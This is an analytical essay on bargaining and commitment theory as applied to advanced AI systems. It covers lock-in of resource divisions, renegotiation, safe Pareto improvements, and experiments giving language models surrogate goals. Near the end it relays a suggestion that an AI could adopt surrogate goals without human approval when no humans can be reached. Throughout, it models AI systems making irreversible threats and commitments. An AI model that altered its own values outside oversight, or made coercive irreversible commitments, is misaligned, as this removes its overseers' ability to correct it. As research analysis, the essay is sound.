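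Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem that, with a rich enough set of conditional commitments, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives both parties at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. This holds even though both parties remain free not to commit. In the 100-unit example, the theorem covers every division that gives each side at least 20. To support an equal split, A and C each commit to accept it if the other's commitment names the same split, and to fight otherwise. Neither can gain by naming something else. The result extends to larger groups if the other parties can coordinate their response to a defector, so the three claimants could support any division that gives each of them at least 10.

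Conditional commitments can also decide who gets an indivisible prize. Each side seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. One side gets the prize if the numbers match, and the other gets it if they differ. A side that picks its number at random guarantees itself an even chance, whatever the other side does.

Committing first need not decide the outcome if the parties choose conditional commitments together. But the theorem does not favour equality. A commitment can hold a 75–25 split in place as firmly as an equal one, so the parties still have to settle on one of many possible agreements. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a property sale in which the buyer and seller must sign the same contract, and they expect talking beforehand to help. Zhu and colleagues note the practical obstacle that the parties may have to reveal their strategies or source code. The folk theorem in *Commitment games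 with conditional information revelation* covers parties with private information, who can agree to disclose it conditionally.

Kalai and colleagues also have the parties choose their commitments simultaneously. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, let them choose one after another and conclude that going first is generally an advantage. Their example is the British prime minister's "letters of last resort", which contain orders for submarine commanders to follow if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its submarines to attack if the prime minister orders retaliation. The prime minister must then either order it and bring on the attack, or rule it out and leave Britain without a deterrent. If Britain had committed first, it could have put the enemy in the same position.

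Conditional commitments can protect an early demand as well as prevent one. A could set up its mechanism to start a fight if C either refused to hand over 75 units or adopted any commitment to resist. A causal C that learned of this while still free to choose would hand over the 75 units and give up the chance to protect itself.

Landis and Schwartzbach also describe a case from blockchains, where users pay a "miner" to include their transactions in a block with limited space. The first user to commit can get its transaction in for free and force the others into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users gain, and only the miner loses. Other rules remove this advantage. Of two escrow systems that hold a buyer's payment until delivery, one gives the same results whether or not the parties can make such commitments, but in the other, a seller can force the buyer to dispute a delivery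 that arrived, which costs the buyer a deposit.

### What it takes for the earliest committers to win

A gets its 60 units only if B and C both learn of its demand before they commit themselves. If B had already committed to 45, the two demands would add up to 105, which is more than there is to divide, and no deal would be possible even if C accepted nothing. A's lead therefore has to be longer than the time B and C need to verify its commitment.

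To profit, A must also be able to ruin any deal that excludes it, and its commitment must last longer than B and C are prepared to wait. Neither B nor C can have already committed to refusing such demands. For B to profit as well, A must leave something for B to take, and C must learn of B's demand while C can still adapt.

These conditions better fit a world where one actor is well ahead than one where many near-equals are racing. In a close race, the models with simultaneous commitments are the better guide, and they mostly predict clashes, delay or an equal split. One actor could still win early, but luck would play a large part.

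## What would make an early division last

If A wins 75 of the 100 units but loses its extra share within a few years, C has had only a temporary setback. Lock-in also requires the division to last, and what keeps a division in place can be quite different from what produced it.

### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define lock-in by how predictable the future has become. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. They measure this uncertainty from the viewpoint of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as chance. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to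 change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it depends on whose abilities count. An AI system built to dislike a certain change might be able to make it but never do so.

For a division of resources, the definition also needs a share, a length of time and a condition about consent. Suppose A's 75% counts as locked in if the observer would give a 90% chance that A's share stays above 70% for the next century, even if C tries throughout to reduce it. The exact figures are arbitrary, but the standard is demanding. A division with a 1% chance of being undone each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk must be about 0.1% over a century, or about one in ten million over a million years.

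A's commitment, the division and A's advantage from it can each last for a different length of time. In Schelling's house sale, the buyer's bet ends once he has bought the house for $16,000, but he keeps the house. A's mechanism might fail after ten years, but if A has fortified its 75 units by then, C would have to attack to get any of them back.

The commitment may also outlast the value of the resource. If the resource is a fuel deposit, it will eventually run out, while the mechanism that A can't switch off remains armed. Or a cheaper source of energy might make the fuel worthless, and A would then gain nothing from its 75% share or its mechanism. A's advantage can outlast both the fuel and the commitment if A spends its extra units on research and gains a ten-year lead in weapons. A would keep that lead even if the mechanism failed and the two sides went back to equal shares. C may therefore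 gain little by outlasting A's commitment.

### Commitments that wear out

Commitments often fail because the reasons behind them stop applying. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, imagine a government that has committed itself to the principle that each country's climate measures should be proportional to its emissions per head. If new evidence shows that its own emissions are much higher than expected, the government has room to compromise. Dutta mentions Canada's talks with the United States over Arctic waters between 1985 and 1988. Canada's public claim to sovereignty at first left its negotiators little room to compromise, but in a later round they avoided the issue, in effect backing down.

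In *Tough Negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model two parties whose commitments last from round to round but lapse at random. A party whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. If the parties' behaviour depends only on the current state of play, there is a single equilibrium outcome, in which they begin with incompatible demands and settle when one of the commitments lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments tend to lapse sooner.

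A simplified version shows why. Suppose that each commitment has the same chance λ of lapsing in any year, that both parties discount the future at a yearly rate r, and that neither gets anything until they agree. A party whose commitment has just lapsed can accept what its rival's demand leaves, or it can bind itself again and wait. The rival will have left it just enough to make accepting as good as waiting. Call this amount V. Someone who waits is equally likely to lapse first and get V, or to see the rival lapse first and get 100 − V. The average of the two is 50, which then has to be discounted for the expected wait:

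V = 50 × 2λ / (2λ + r) = 100λ / (2λ + r)

With a discount rate of 5%, this gives the following results.

| Average life of a commitment | Share of the party that lapses first | Share of the other party | Average wait for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49 | 51 | 6 months |
| 10 years | 40 | 60 | 5 years |
| 40 years | 25 | 75 | 20 years |
| 100 years | 14 | 86 | 50 years |

If A binds itself while C is still flexible, A can avoid the wait by leaving C exactly V. To take 75 units this way, A needs commitments that last 40 years on average. If both parties discount the future at only 1% a year, the required average rises to 200 years, because a patient C loses less by waiting for A's mechanism to fail. AI systems that expect to exist for a very long time might be patient in this sense.

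These results assume that C can bind itself for as long as A can. If A's commitment lasts a century on average and C's only ten years, C's will probably lapse first, and C would settle for about 6 units. Ellingsen and Miettinen likewise find that a party can expect a larger share if it is more committed, more patient or less averse to risk than the other. The calculation also assumes that C loses only time by refusing A's demand. If refusal starts a fight immediately, C can't wait for the mechanism to fail.

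Dutta objects that commitments in this model decay at the same rate whatever the parties have demanded, even if the rival has offered generous terms. If the penalty for conceding grows with the size of the concession, as in Dutta's own model, C will give way more easily to a moderate demand from A than to an extreme one. A then has a reason to ask for less than the simplified calculation suggests.

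It is also unclear how lasting commitments would work among three or more parties. Miettinen and Vanberg let commitments last for only one round because their model would otherwise become unmanageable as the number of parties grows. And people don't always choose commitments that will hold. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose a minimum share to demand and a cost for backing down from it. They commonly chose a cost too low to hold them to their demand, although proposers conceded more to credible demands.

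### When a division becomes a precedent

A division can outlast the commitment behind it if it becomes the precedent for later rounds. This happens in Pei's model, where each commitment lasts only one round. The resource is perishable, like a day's supply of electricity. If the parties make incompatible demands, they lose that round's supply, but the precedent stays the same.

Changing the precedent can be worth far more than winning a single round. If the parties value each round at 99% of the one before, all future rounds together are worth 99 times as much as the current one. With 100 units a round, a party that moves the precedent from half the units to all of them gains almost 5,000 units in future rounds, while 50 extra units are at stake in the current round.

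In the equilibria where both parties nearly always demand half, this gain gives them little reason to demand everything, because doing so works only against a rival that has stayed flexible. Against a rival that demands half, it destroys the round's supply and leaves the precedent unchanged, so the aggressor loses 50 units and gains nothing. In this example, each party stays flexible in about 1% of rounds to save the small cost of committing. That is just often enough to make demanding everything as attractive as demanding half, because a 1% chance of gaining about 5,000 units is worth roughly the 50 units that the aggressor risks.

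If committing costs 1 unit and the parties care only about the number of units they get, Pei's equations imply that each party demands everything about once in 5,000 rounds. The equal precedent lasts for about 245,000 rounds on average, because it changes only when one party demands everything and the other happens to be flexible. A precedent that gives one side everything lasts for nearly 100 million rounds.

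A precedent of 75 to 25 doesn't last in either of two equilibria, but what replaces it depends on how the parties came to have it. If they start with it, there is an equilibrium in which they move to demanding half, and each can expect close to half over the long run. In the equilibrium in which they start from equal shares, a party that somehow obtained a precedent of 75 would immediately demand everything, and the other would stay flexible and let it.

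Pei assumes that both parties are very patient and value the future equally, that commitments require little sacrifice, and that the parties' behaviour depends only on the current precedent. Pei also excludes equilibria in which the parties would gain much by renegotiating. The model fits recurring income better than land, because whoever occupies land doesn't have to win it again each year.

The short life of the commitments matters most for C. Suppose A's demand for 75 binds for only one round. C can accept and get 25 in every round, or refuse and get 20 now but 50 in each later round, because refusing preserves an equal precedent. C should refuse as long as it values each round at more than a sixth of the one before. This holds for a causal agent too, since its refusal causes the equal precedent to survive. But if A's mechanism will repeat the demand in every round forever, there is no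 equal precedent to protect, and C can only choose between 25 and 20.

### Why permanent terms are harder to impose

The prospect of a lasting division also affects how the parties bargain over it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states choosing between two deals, each of which favors a different state. Each state holds out, hoping the other will concede, and both lose by waiting. Once they have a deal, each deters the other from cheating by threatening to stop cooperating.

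Political scientists had argued that caring more about the future makes cooperation easier, because the threat of retaliation for breaking a deal then deters states more. Fearon shows that it can also make the bargaining harder. A better deal is worth more the longer it lasts, and a patient state loses little by conceding tomorrow instead of today. Governments writing the rules of a trade regime therefore have more reason to hold out than central banks defending a currency for a few months, which should settle quickly.

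Suppose the two deals divide 100 units a year, one 75 to 25 and the other 25 to 75, and each state loses 20 units a year until they reach a deal. If neither concedes immediately, Fearon's formula gives an average delay of about 11 years at a 5% discount rate and about 56 years at a 1% rate.

Unequal deals are also harder to enforce, since the state with the smaller share has more to gain by cheating. Suppose cheating brings 150 units a year until the other state notices and ends cooperation for good. With the 5% discount rate, the threat of losing cooperation deters cheating on an equal deal if the other state would notice within about ten and a half years. To deter the state with the smaller share of a 75–25 deal, the other state would have to notice within about six years. A weaker state suffers more without a deal, so it will accept worse terms before it cheats.

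Fearon's states can both still back down. If A can't, and C knows it, C gains nothing by holding out, but it might gain by fighting if the division will last. In the 100-unit example, the prize is fixed. Suppose instead that the resource yields 100 units every year, that the division will last T years, and that each side still loses 30 units once if they fight. C can then expect 50T − 30 units from fighting, compared with 25T from accepting 25 units a year. Fighting is better for C if the division will last more than about 14 months. For a ten-year division, C would insist on at least 47 units a year.

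A causal agent that gives way over a single year's output might fight over a permanent division. To impose permanent terms, A has to threaten a loss that grows with the stakes, such as destroying the resource or permanently preventing C from using it. Such a threat is possible, but it needs a much more destructive mechanism than the one in the original example.

### How growth changes the shares

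A division can also disappear without anyone breaking an agreement. Suppose A and C start with 75 and 25 units and can both expand their holdings. If they grow at the same rate, A keeps 75% of the total. If C grows faster, the time it needs to catch up is the natural logarithm of 75/25 (about 1.1) divided by the difference in growth rates. C catches up in about 110 years if the difference is one percentage point a year, and in about 22 years if it is five.

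A larger initial share prolongs A's lead by less than one might expect. With a one-point difference in growth rates, a 60–40 division takes about 41 years to even out. The 79–21 division, A's best possible demand, takes about 132 years, only 22 more than a 75–25 division. If AI makes economies grow much faster, differences in growth rates might also be larger. A difference of 50 percentage points would erase A's lead in just over two years.

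The same arithmetic can favour A. If A grows one percentage point a year faster than C, it has 90% of the total after 110 years and 96% after 220. C may still be richer than it was at the start, but it will have much less bargaining power in future.

Which side grows faster depends partly on how much each reinvests. If both earn 10% a year on what they hold, and C reinvests 60% of its income while A reinvests half, C grows at 6% and A at 5%. Larger holdings may also grow faster because of their size. If growth rates are proportional to holdings, and A starts at 3% a year and C at 1%, A's holding approaches infinity in the equations after about 33 years, while C's rises only from 25 to 37.5. Physical limits would stop A well before that, but C might never catch up. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to work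 somewhat like this, with even a small lead soon becoming a decisive advantage.

Faster growth raises C's share only if C can keep what it gains. A could set its mechanism to demand 75% of everything that either side ever produces, and growth would then make both richer without changing their shares. Growth also needs room to expand. Once the parties have claimed all the available territory, their shares of it stay the same unless someone trades or seizes some.

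### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Few past arrangements have lasted long enough for this arithmetic to matter. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could change that. Past regimes fell because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technologies favoured new values, or their own people rebelled. An institution run by AI systems might be able to avoid all of these.

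An institution enforcing the division would first need to preserve its aims. A written constitution leaves a lot open to interpretation, but the institution could store an entire AI system to judge new cases. If it stored copies in many places, error correction would keep them exact, and only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all.

The institution would also have to keep its working systems loyal to those aims as they learned. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, give it the relevant facts and ask what to do. It could test its systems in simulated crises, reset them often, and take a majority vote among copies with slightly different experiences. If a line of reasoning might still change the systems' values, a sufficiently cautious institution could forbid it, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

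Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about preventing such drift than about preserving information, because they can't rule out every cause. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilisation. They are especially confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, where a society could stop changing. These claims are about what is feasible, and are much less informative about whether anyone would choose it.

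The claim about millions of years also assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. It could then produce far more loyal AI systems than there were people or disloyal systems, and assign one to watch each person if necessary. In a multipolar world, A couldn't do this to C, which would have its own AI systems and weapons. Finnveden and colleagues point out that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other states defeated it. They consider the problem of foreign intervention solved only if the world is highly unified.

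Even in a multipolar world, A could use the technology to preserve its own aims and keep its own systems loyal to them, so its commitment might hardly decay at all. In the simplified version of Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, this would let A take almost everything if C were still flexible. If C had the same technology and had already bound itself, the two would face an extremely long standoff. Either way, the technology would make the commitment last, but it would not by itself protect the division from C or anyone else strong enough to attack it.

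Finnveden and colleagues also describe how several powers with different values could create such an institution together, by designing AI systems that represent a compromise between them and giving those systems enough military power to enforce it. They present this as a way for willing parties to cooperate, but C might also agree under pressure, if A's mechanism would start a fight unless C helped to build the enforcer. If C prefers a permanent 25 units to the fight, it will help. Once the enforcer exists, the division no longer depends on A's mechanism or A's strength.

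### Lasting divisions without a single dominant power

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". An effect is path-dependent if it could easily have failed to occur, and persistent if it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. The term covers cases where those in power could change course but never will. It also covers cases where society keeps changing but an early event still shapes where it ends up, as might happen if either the United States or China came to dominate the world. By this standard, A's early commitment could matter for a very long time even if the 75–25 division itself did not last.

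MacAskill describes several ways this could happen without a single dominant power. A country could use AI systems to make its institutions permanent, and then hold on to its share of world power. Two countries could also agree on a treaty and build it into all their military and law-enforcement AI systems. Each would have to verify that the other had done so, which would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally.

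An early division could also last without any agreement. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, even a weak party can keep what it has, and the first allocation may last indefinitely. Past defensive advantages were temporary, since attackers eventually found ways around castles and trenches, but MacAskill thinks that star systems might be different. If nobody can conquer a settled star system, whichever groups are strongest when settlement begins could hold most of the resources from then on. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies might take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours.

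Strong defences would help A after the division, but before it they would weaken A's position, because A has little to threaten C with if C can easily protect its half. A therefore does best if it can still do great damage when the division is made and neither side can do so afterwards. Unclaimed resources are a partial exception, because A could take most of them by arriving first, and C could not then dislodge A, whatever decision theory C followed.

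MacAskill doubts that power would stay evenly spread for long. He expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or coalition far more powerful than the rest, and dominant powers would probably try to secure their position. A multipolar division might then give way to a more concentrated one, although an early advantage could help determine who became dominant.

A lasting division might not need a permanent commitment at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues had similarly argued that an institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and add more as its technology and experience improved.

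Whether an early division lasts depends on how the risk of failure changes from one period to the next. Suppose there are ten periods, adding up to over 10,000 years. If each has a 10% chance of failure, the chance of getting through all ten is only 35%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the chance of never failing is about 81%. A world government might reduce its risks like this, since it would have no outside rivals and could suppress rivals at home. A would have to do so while C and others used the same years to strengthen their own positions.

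## Whether the parties would renegotiate the division

C would like to renegotiate a 75–25 division, but every party bound by the division must consent to a new one, and each will consent only if it gains. A peaceful 75–25 split wastes none of the 100 units, so any extra unit for C has to come out of A's share. A can therefore be expected to refuse, and it can do so indefinitely.

Unlike an unequal but peaceful division, a fight wastes 60 units and leaves each side expecting only 20. Renegotiation can therefore help the parties avoid a fight, but it can't get C a larger share when the division is already peaceful.

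### How the prospect of renegotiation weakens a threat

C decides whether to accept 25 before any fight starts, and it may already expect A to renegotiate. Suppose A can still call off its mechanism after C refuses. A deal at that point would save 60 units, and if the two sides split the saving equally, each would end up with 50. C would therefore refuse the 25 if it put the chance of such a deal above one sixth, just as it would if it suspected a bluff.

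Schelling's house buyer has the same problem. He has agreed to forfeit $5,000 to a third party if he pays more than $16,000 for a house he values at $20,000. If the seller won't go that low, there is no sale and the third party gets nothing. The buyer can therefore pay the third party $500 to cancel the agreement and then buy the house for $18,000. The buyer gains $1,500, the third party gains $500, and a seller who foresees this can ignore the agreement. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) contrasts contracts with capital investment because firms can easily undo a contract once all its parties would gain by doing so.

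A can avoid the problem by destroying the off switch, as it did in the original example. No deal can then stop the fight, which makes the threat stronger but leaves A no way out if it has misjudged C. As a compromise, A could drop its demand only if C turns out to have made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that an AI system might reject this because a rival that sees the escape clause can exploit it by demanding a lot. For example, C could commit to demanding 79, and A would back down and take 21.

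### Commitments that survive renegotiation

Economists call a commitment renegotiation-proof if its parties would not agree to change it even after it has failed to deter anyone. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract commits the firm to produce so much that entry would be unprofitable. If the competitor enters anyway, overproduction hurts the firm and its workers, so they rewrite the contract. If the firm and its workers have the same information, the competitor can expect them to do this, so the contract does not deter it from entering.

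The result changes if the firm or the workers have private information by then. Terms that allow a cut in output in one situation might give the better-informed side a reason to misreport its situation. The two sides may therefore be unable to agree on a cut that would help them both, so the threat of overproduction can remain.

*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) gives a simpler example based on the ultimatum game. The proposer can leave the responder either 1 or 3, and she gets 0 if she refuses. She would accept 1, so he offers 1. But suppose she signs a contract with an outsider that requires her to pay the outsider 0.5 if she accepts the offer, and the outsider to pay her 0.5 if she refuses. After a low offer she gets 0.5 either way, so she loses nothing by refusing.

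If the outsider can see the low offer, the contract is useless, because he is about to lose 0.5 and both of them would gain if he waived his fee and she accepted. But if he can't see the offer, he may suspect that she has been offered 3 and only wants to avoid paying him. So he rejects any change that cuts his fee, her threat to refuse a low offer remains credible, and the proposer offers 3. *Commitment without Reputation* extends the analysis to games with private information and finds that if the contract is public, the second mover gets the best payoff that any renegotiation-proof strategy allows.

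This method has limits. In another of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and the outsider's ignorance doesn't help the second mover. Even in the ultimatum game, the contract fails if the outsider can later verify what the proposer offered. A would also have to make its commitment clear to C while keeping its contract partner unsure of what C had done. That would be hard if powerful AI systems could show one another their records, and even harder if a ruinous fight would come next.

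### Trades that could reopen a peaceful split

The parties would leave the 75–25 division alone only if they valued every unit equally and had nothing else to exchange. Suppose the resource is land, and each unit yields two units of output a year when C works it but only one when A does. A produces 75 and C produces 50. If A leases 30 units of land to C for 45 units of output a year, A's income rises to 90 and C's to 65. C now works 55 of the 100 units of land, but A still owns 75 and has the higher income.

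Parties that value resources differently can also gain from trade. Suppose the 100 units are half energy and half territory, and A starts with three quarters of each. A values a unit of energy at 1.5 and a unit of territory at 0.5, while C values them the other way round. At first A's holdings are worth 75 to A and C's are worth 25 to C. If C swaps its 12.5 units of energy for 12.5 units of A's territory, these values rise to 87.5 and 37.5. But if A bargained harder, it could get all of C's energy for slightly more than 4 units of territory. C would still gain a little, and A would end up with about 83 of the 100 units.

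A might pay C to sign a treaty that replaces the mechanism but keeps the same division. If the mechanism went off by accident, A would lose 55 units and C only 5, so A has much more to gain from disarming it. But A would want assurance that C wouldn't reopen the division once the threat was gone.

New information is another reason to reopen a deal. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* describes parties who accept some inefficiency in order to share a risk. Once they learn the outcome, they no longer need to share the risk. A and C might agree to divide all future fuel finds 75 to 25 because neither knows where the fuel is. If they then find a deposit next to C, it may be more efficient for C to keep the fuel and compensate A.

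Most of these trades make both sides richer and leave A ahead. C would gain most from news that it was stronger than anyone thought. If both sides learned that C had a 60% chance of winning a fight, the fight would be worth 30 to C and 10 to A. Both would then prefer a division of 65 to A and 35 to C over fighting, and A would have a reason to concede 10 units, provided its mechanism still allowed it to.

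### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how parties bargain that is a Pareto improvement however they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduce the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) with an example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts but can't predict. If both commissions demand the desert and send troops, each country gets a payoff of −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

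The parliaments could jointly tell their commissions to keep the armies at home and to treat conflicting unarmed claims as if they were as bad as war. The commissions would then face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should choose the same way. If both demand the desert, the countries get 1 each instead of −3. For this result, Oesterheld and Conitzer have to assume that the commissions never pick an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each instruction must also depend on the other country giving the matching one, since otherwise one country could send its army and take the desert.

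Simulated conflict applies this idea to war between AI systems. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and honour the result. In the 100-unit example, a fair coin toss for all 100 units could replace the fight. Suppose A and C each bind themselves to demanding 75 with probability five sixths, one of the stable patterns described earlier. They clash about 69% of the time, and each expects about 29 units. If they keep the same demands but toss a coin whenever they clash, each expects 50.

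Suppose A has bound itself first and C will yield. There would have been no fight, so the SPI changes nothing and the division is still 75 to 25. C would prefer the coin toss, which is worth 50 to it, and would refuse A's demand if it could count on one. A will therefore agree to simulated conflict only if C will keep conceding as though refusal were worth 20.

The Center on Long-Term Risk sees an advantage in SPIs of this kind leaving bargaining power unchanged. The parties don't need to agree on what is fair, and neither becomes more exploitable by lowering its demands. But an SPI can therefore make an early grab for resources less dangerous for everyone and still leave C with 25 units.

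### Surrogate goals

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished 2016 work. Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. The idea is to give an AI agent an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about, in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead of the ones the owner cares about.

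*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her spending it on the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is as likely to give in as before. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing. In one variant, the agent treats the harmless threat as slightly worse than the harmful one, which gives Alice a reason to threaten to burn the money.

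C could similarly build a successor that treated some harmless but expensive display by A as if it were a fight. If the successor gave in, A would still get 75. C would gain only if the successor refused and A carried out the threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios in which someone makes a threat. Simply explaining the goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, did best at making a model respond to money-burning threats as it would to ordinary ones. A three-step method was a close second. The model detects the surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and answers the translation in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

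The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, and newer models may do better at the task.

The experiment doesn't show whether threateners would believe the agent has the goal. Alice has to trust that the agent cares as much about burned money as about negative advertising. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides often won't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. The test scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. Real targets have other options, such as running advertisements of their own, and it isn't obvious what the matching response to a money-burning threat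 would be.

### A worked token game

Simulated conflict requires each side to trust that the other will bargain as though the war were real. Token games avoid the need for this trust. Players agree on what they will do in the real game for each combination of written moves, then write their moves and reveal them at the same time. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes two countries using a token game to settle a dispute over a seaway opened by melting ice, with promises that outsiders can check afterwards.

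*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a version based on Chicken, with payments between the players. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Original game (first player, second player) | Token game (first player, second player) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
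| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in the token game. This halves the differences between payoffs, so each player's preferences among gambles stay the same. In both games, for instance, a player is indifferent between daring and swerving when the other dares with probability one sixth. The players therefore have no reason to dare more often in the token game, and each outcome is at least as good for both of them as the same outcome in the original game.

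The extra value comes from letting the second player concede, a move they would not normally make because swerving always gives them more. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0, whether the first dares or swerves. But if the tokens show that only the first player dares, the players can agree that the second will concede and the first will transfer 3 in return, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both tokens are "dare", the players hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. They could avoid the crash altogether, but a milder penalty would make daring more attractive.

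The 100-unit example has no unused move of this kind. Suppose each side either demands 75 or stays flexible. The possible peaceful results are 75–25, 50–50 and 25–75. Each already uses all 100 units, so changing any of them would hurt one side. A rule that multiplies every payoff by one constant and adds another, while leaving 75 and 25 unchanged, must leave every other payoff unchanged too. The fight would therefore still be worth 20 to each side, even if they could make payments to one another.

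Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by bringing in an outside bettor, who buys in advance the right to a payment if the tokens show a clash. When they do, the players divide the resource peacefully, keep 20 units each and give the other 60 to the bettor. The incentives don't change, because a clash still brings each player only 20. If clashes happen 69% of the time, the right is worth about 42 units. Selling it for that price and sharing the proceeds would raise each side's expected total from 29 units to 50.

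This scheme requires that the sale doesn't influence how the players choose and that there is some chance of a clash. If A has already bound itself and everyone is certain that C will yield, the right is worthless. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the scheme can't improve anything when all the outcomes the players might reach have the same total value and no other outcome has a higher total. A guaranteed 75–25 division of a fixed resource meets these conditions.

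### When agents would accept such an improvement

An SPI that would benefit everyone may still fail because each party fears what the others will do with it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that act through computer programs able to read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If the defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome and both programs propose the same improvement, they take it. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

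DiGiovanni and colleagues find that each agent does at least as well with a program of this kind as without one, provided the agent is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. For this result to hold, the agents also have to choose their programs independently, know all the payoffs and be able to read the code precisely. When two programs are equally good, an agent must also prefer the one that renegotiates.

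The agents could still disagree about which improvement to make. After a clash, C might propose a fair coin toss while A insists on a 75% chance of winning. To reduce this risk, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. Under similar assumptions about punishment, each agent then does at least as well as it would in its least favourite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no agent can do better without another doing worse.

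This guarantee is weak when the parties are dividing a fixed resource. A's least favourite efficient outcome gives all 100 units to C, so A is guaranteed only 0, which is less than the 20 it would get from a fight. The guarantee would help only if war were worse for both sides than complete surrender, as it might be if one of them had a doomsday device.

The assumption about punishment is also open to doubt. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that agents might base their demands on crude facts about each other, such as whether a rival uses SPIs at all. DiGiovanni and colleagues' program also offers its fallback too freely, so a rival risks little by bargaining harder. The Center thinks making the offer conditional would probably fix this.

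A may also raise its original demand because it expects an SPI to soften any clash. Without an SPI, demanding 75 beats an equal split only if more than about 55% of targets would yield. If an SPI makes the worst result a coin toss worth 50, A does no worse than an equal split even when its demand fails. C might therefore take part only if A demands the same amount as it would have if C had not joined, a condition the Center calls participation independence. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires A to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that C wouldn't take part. A system that demands 60% whether or not C takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known C wouldn't, meets the first condition but not the second.

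### When one side commits first

DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open what happens when the agents commit one after another, which matters here because A's advantage over C comes from moving first. The second mover might learn something about the first from its willingness to renegotiate. In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may not depend on simultaneous commitment, but says this needs more checking.

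If A has already bound itself and C is sure to yield, A has little to gain from an SPI. Offering one could leave A 25 units worse off if C responded by holding out for the coin toss. A has more reason to agree to one beforehand, while it doesn't know whether C will yield or has made a demand of its own. C may also need to adopt a surrogate goal before it sets its demands. Otherwise, the system setting them knows that it won't suffer from the threats they provoke, and A may refuse to go along.

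The Center expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but it doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, because AI systems or the people overseeing them might rule them out by mistake. In one of its examples, a developer forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests letting the system adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't reach any humans. It also plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering alternatives.

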